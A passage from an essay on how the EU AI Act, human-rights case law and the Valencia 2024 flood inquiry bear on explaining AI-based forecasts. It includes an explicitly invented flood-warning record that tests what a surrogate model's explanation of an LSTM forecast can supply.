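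| Use of the forecast | High-risk under Annex III | Right to an explanation under Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that a named person will reoffend | Yes | Yes, if the decision significantly affects them |
| Which emergency call to answer first | Yes | Yes, on the same condition |
| Crime forecast for a map square, used to plan patrols | Probably not | Probably not |
| River forecast used for a public warning | Probably not | Probably not |
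| Flood model that works as a safety component in the water supply | Yes | No |
| Flood model that ranks streets for rescue crews | Probably | Probably, on the same condition |

The same flood network could therefore be outside the list when it supports a warning and inside it when the fire service uses it to decide which street gets the first boat. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026) cover emergency dispatch and law enforcement, and the final version may change some of these boundaries. In *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*, the European Emergency Number Association (EENA) expects that emergency services will have to review some of their practices to comply.

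### When the duties start

The main duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new dates as December 2027 for Annex III and August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. A network that predicts whether patients on a ward will deteriorate may, as a medical device, fall into the second group, which Article 86 doesn't cover.

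The postponed duties will require suppliers, among other things, to build systems that log events automatically, allow human oversight, and are interpretable enough for users to use them appropriately. Organisations using the systems will have to keep the logs for at least six months. A surrogate could help users interpret a system's output, but the Act doesn't require a surrogate or a readable model.

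It is less clear when people can start using Article 86. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponement applies to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so someone could argue that it has applied since August 2026. But the rules that make a system high-risk are among those postponed, so until they apply there may be no high-risk systems for Article 86 to cover. A cautious agency would prepare its explanations now. A person who wants an explanation before December 2027 would be better off relying on the GDPR where it applies.

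Older systems may have even longer to comply. Those already in use when the duties begin generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but FEDIL's *AI Act update* lists a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for certain high-risk systems used by public authorities. A police force that keeps an old model for predicting reoffending unchanged could avoid most of the duties for nearly four more years.

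### What officials had to justify after the Valencia floods

The law still limits officials' discretion over flood warnings. In *Budayeva v. Russia* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated the right to life of people killed by a mudslide, because the authorities had ignored specialists' warnings and had not set up a working system to alert residents. States have considerable freedom in how they meet their duty to protect life, and the court does not expect the impossible. But relatives can demand an effective inquiry into what officials knew and did.

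The floods of 29 October 2024, which killed more than 220 people in the Spanish province of Valencia, show what such an inquiry covers. Spain's weather agency had issued a red warning for heavy rain before eight that morning. The regional government sent its alert to mobile phones at 20:11, after water had swept through several towns. An investigating judge in Catarroja, one of those towns, has since examined whether the delay amounted to criminal negligence, a question that doesn't depend on what kind of model produced the forecasts.

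Much of the dispute is about what information reached whom, and when. The regional government complained that the river authority had sent no warning about the Poyo ravine for about two and a half hours in the afternoon, while the water rose. At 18:43 the authority reported a flow of 1,686 cubic metres per second. In 2025 the judge took the view that officials had enough information from other sources to act sooner. On either account, the important evidence is a series of timestamped messages, followed by an hour and a half in which no alert went out.

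A surrogate might show why a network had forecast a large flood, but not who read the forecast or why they waited an hour and a half. Its explanation would matter if it had led an official to wait, for example by showing that a high forecast depended on rain that seemed to be moving away. The inquiry would then need to know exactly what was on the official's screen at the time.

The judge also criticised the content of the alert, which told people to avoid travelling when those in basements and on ground floors needed to go upstairs. A flood concept could help here, because people need different instructions in a flash flood than in a slow thaw. For the same reason, a wrong concept could be dangerous. An agency that mistook a flash flood for "delayed snowmelt" might advise people to move their cars.

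### A warning record

Levinkopf and colleagues claim that their framework directly increases accountability. They have published the trained surrogates and the extracted concepts, which helps because an outsider can rerun the same version later. An agency would need much more, as the invented record below shows.

At 06:00 on Thursday, the LSTM forecasts a flow of 140 cubic metres per second for Friday morning in the steep, rocky basin of the earlier example. The river overflows at 120, and the surrogate again returns 124. The duty forecaster issues a warning at 07:10. The last column gives the ruling or inquiry that suggests each entry. Neither the credit ruling nor *Loomis* binds a flood agency, but both are useful guides to what a reviewer would ask.

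| Entry | Thursday, 07:10 | Can the surrogate supply it? | Why a reviewer would ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast and versions | 140 for Friday morning; version numbers of the LSTM and surrogate; weather forecast from midnight; read at 06:20 | No, except its own version | Valencia: what officials knew, and when |
| Surrogate's account | 124, made up of wet-soil storm 77, flash flood 18, rainfall-runoff 14 and a constant of 15 | Yes, as a suggestion to check | Credit ruling: the procedure actually applied |
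| Check on the LSTM | With dry soil in the inputs, its forecast falls from 140 to 85 | No, it only suggests the check | Credit ruling: how different data would change the result |
| Fidelity for this type of event | Same side of 120 as the LSTM in 48 of 60 similar cases | No, someone has to test it | *Loomis*: cautions that accompany a score |
| Disagreement | Surrogate 16 lower; both above 120 | Only its own half of the comparison | Credit ruling: gap between the real and reported results |
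| The LSTM's record on this river | Warned of 9 of 12 floods; 6 false alarms | No, this comes from the gauge | *Loomis*: local validation |
| Forecaster's reasons | Upstream gauge rose from 40 to 65 in three hours; field probes show saturated soil | No | *Loomis*: independent reasons; Valencia: why officials acted or waited |

The surrogate fully supplies only one of the seven entries, and that entry needs the check in the row below it. Here the check supports the wet-soil explanation, although a forecast that falls when the soil is dry could also depend on other things. The agency would have to calculate the fidelity figure itself, using past wet-soil storms in which the LSTM's forecast was near the warning level. Agreement of 80 per cent in those storms is a reason for caution, whatever the surrogate's average over all rivers.

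When an explanation was produced matters as much as the numbers in it. If the agency retrained the LSTM in November and produced the explanation in December for an inquiry, the concepts might differ from the ones the forecaster saw. The agency should therefore save the explanation when it appears and label any later reconstruction as such.

At 10:00 a new weather forecast arrives. The LSTM now predicts 112, below the level at which the river overflows, and the surrogate returns 128. The extra 16 units are only error in copying the LSTM, so the surrogate's figure is not a second opinion and does not justify keeping the warning in force.

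The forecaster may still have good reasons to keep the warning. The upstream gauge has reached 95 and is still rising. If the agency's records also show that the LSTM's forecasts for wet-soil storms on this river have averaged 10 per cent too low, correcting for that would put Friday's flow at about 124. The 10:00 entry should give these reasons and state that the two models' forecasts fall on opposite sides of the warning level. The message to the public should leave out the surrogate's concepts.

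Over a few years, such records would also show whether forecasters exercise any judgement. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with scores like those from COMPAS in about 10 per cent of cases. There is no reason to think this figure is right for floods, but if a service's staff had followed the LSTM in all 300 forecasts issued near the warning level, a reviewer could fairly ask whether the reasons in the last row had ever affected a decision.
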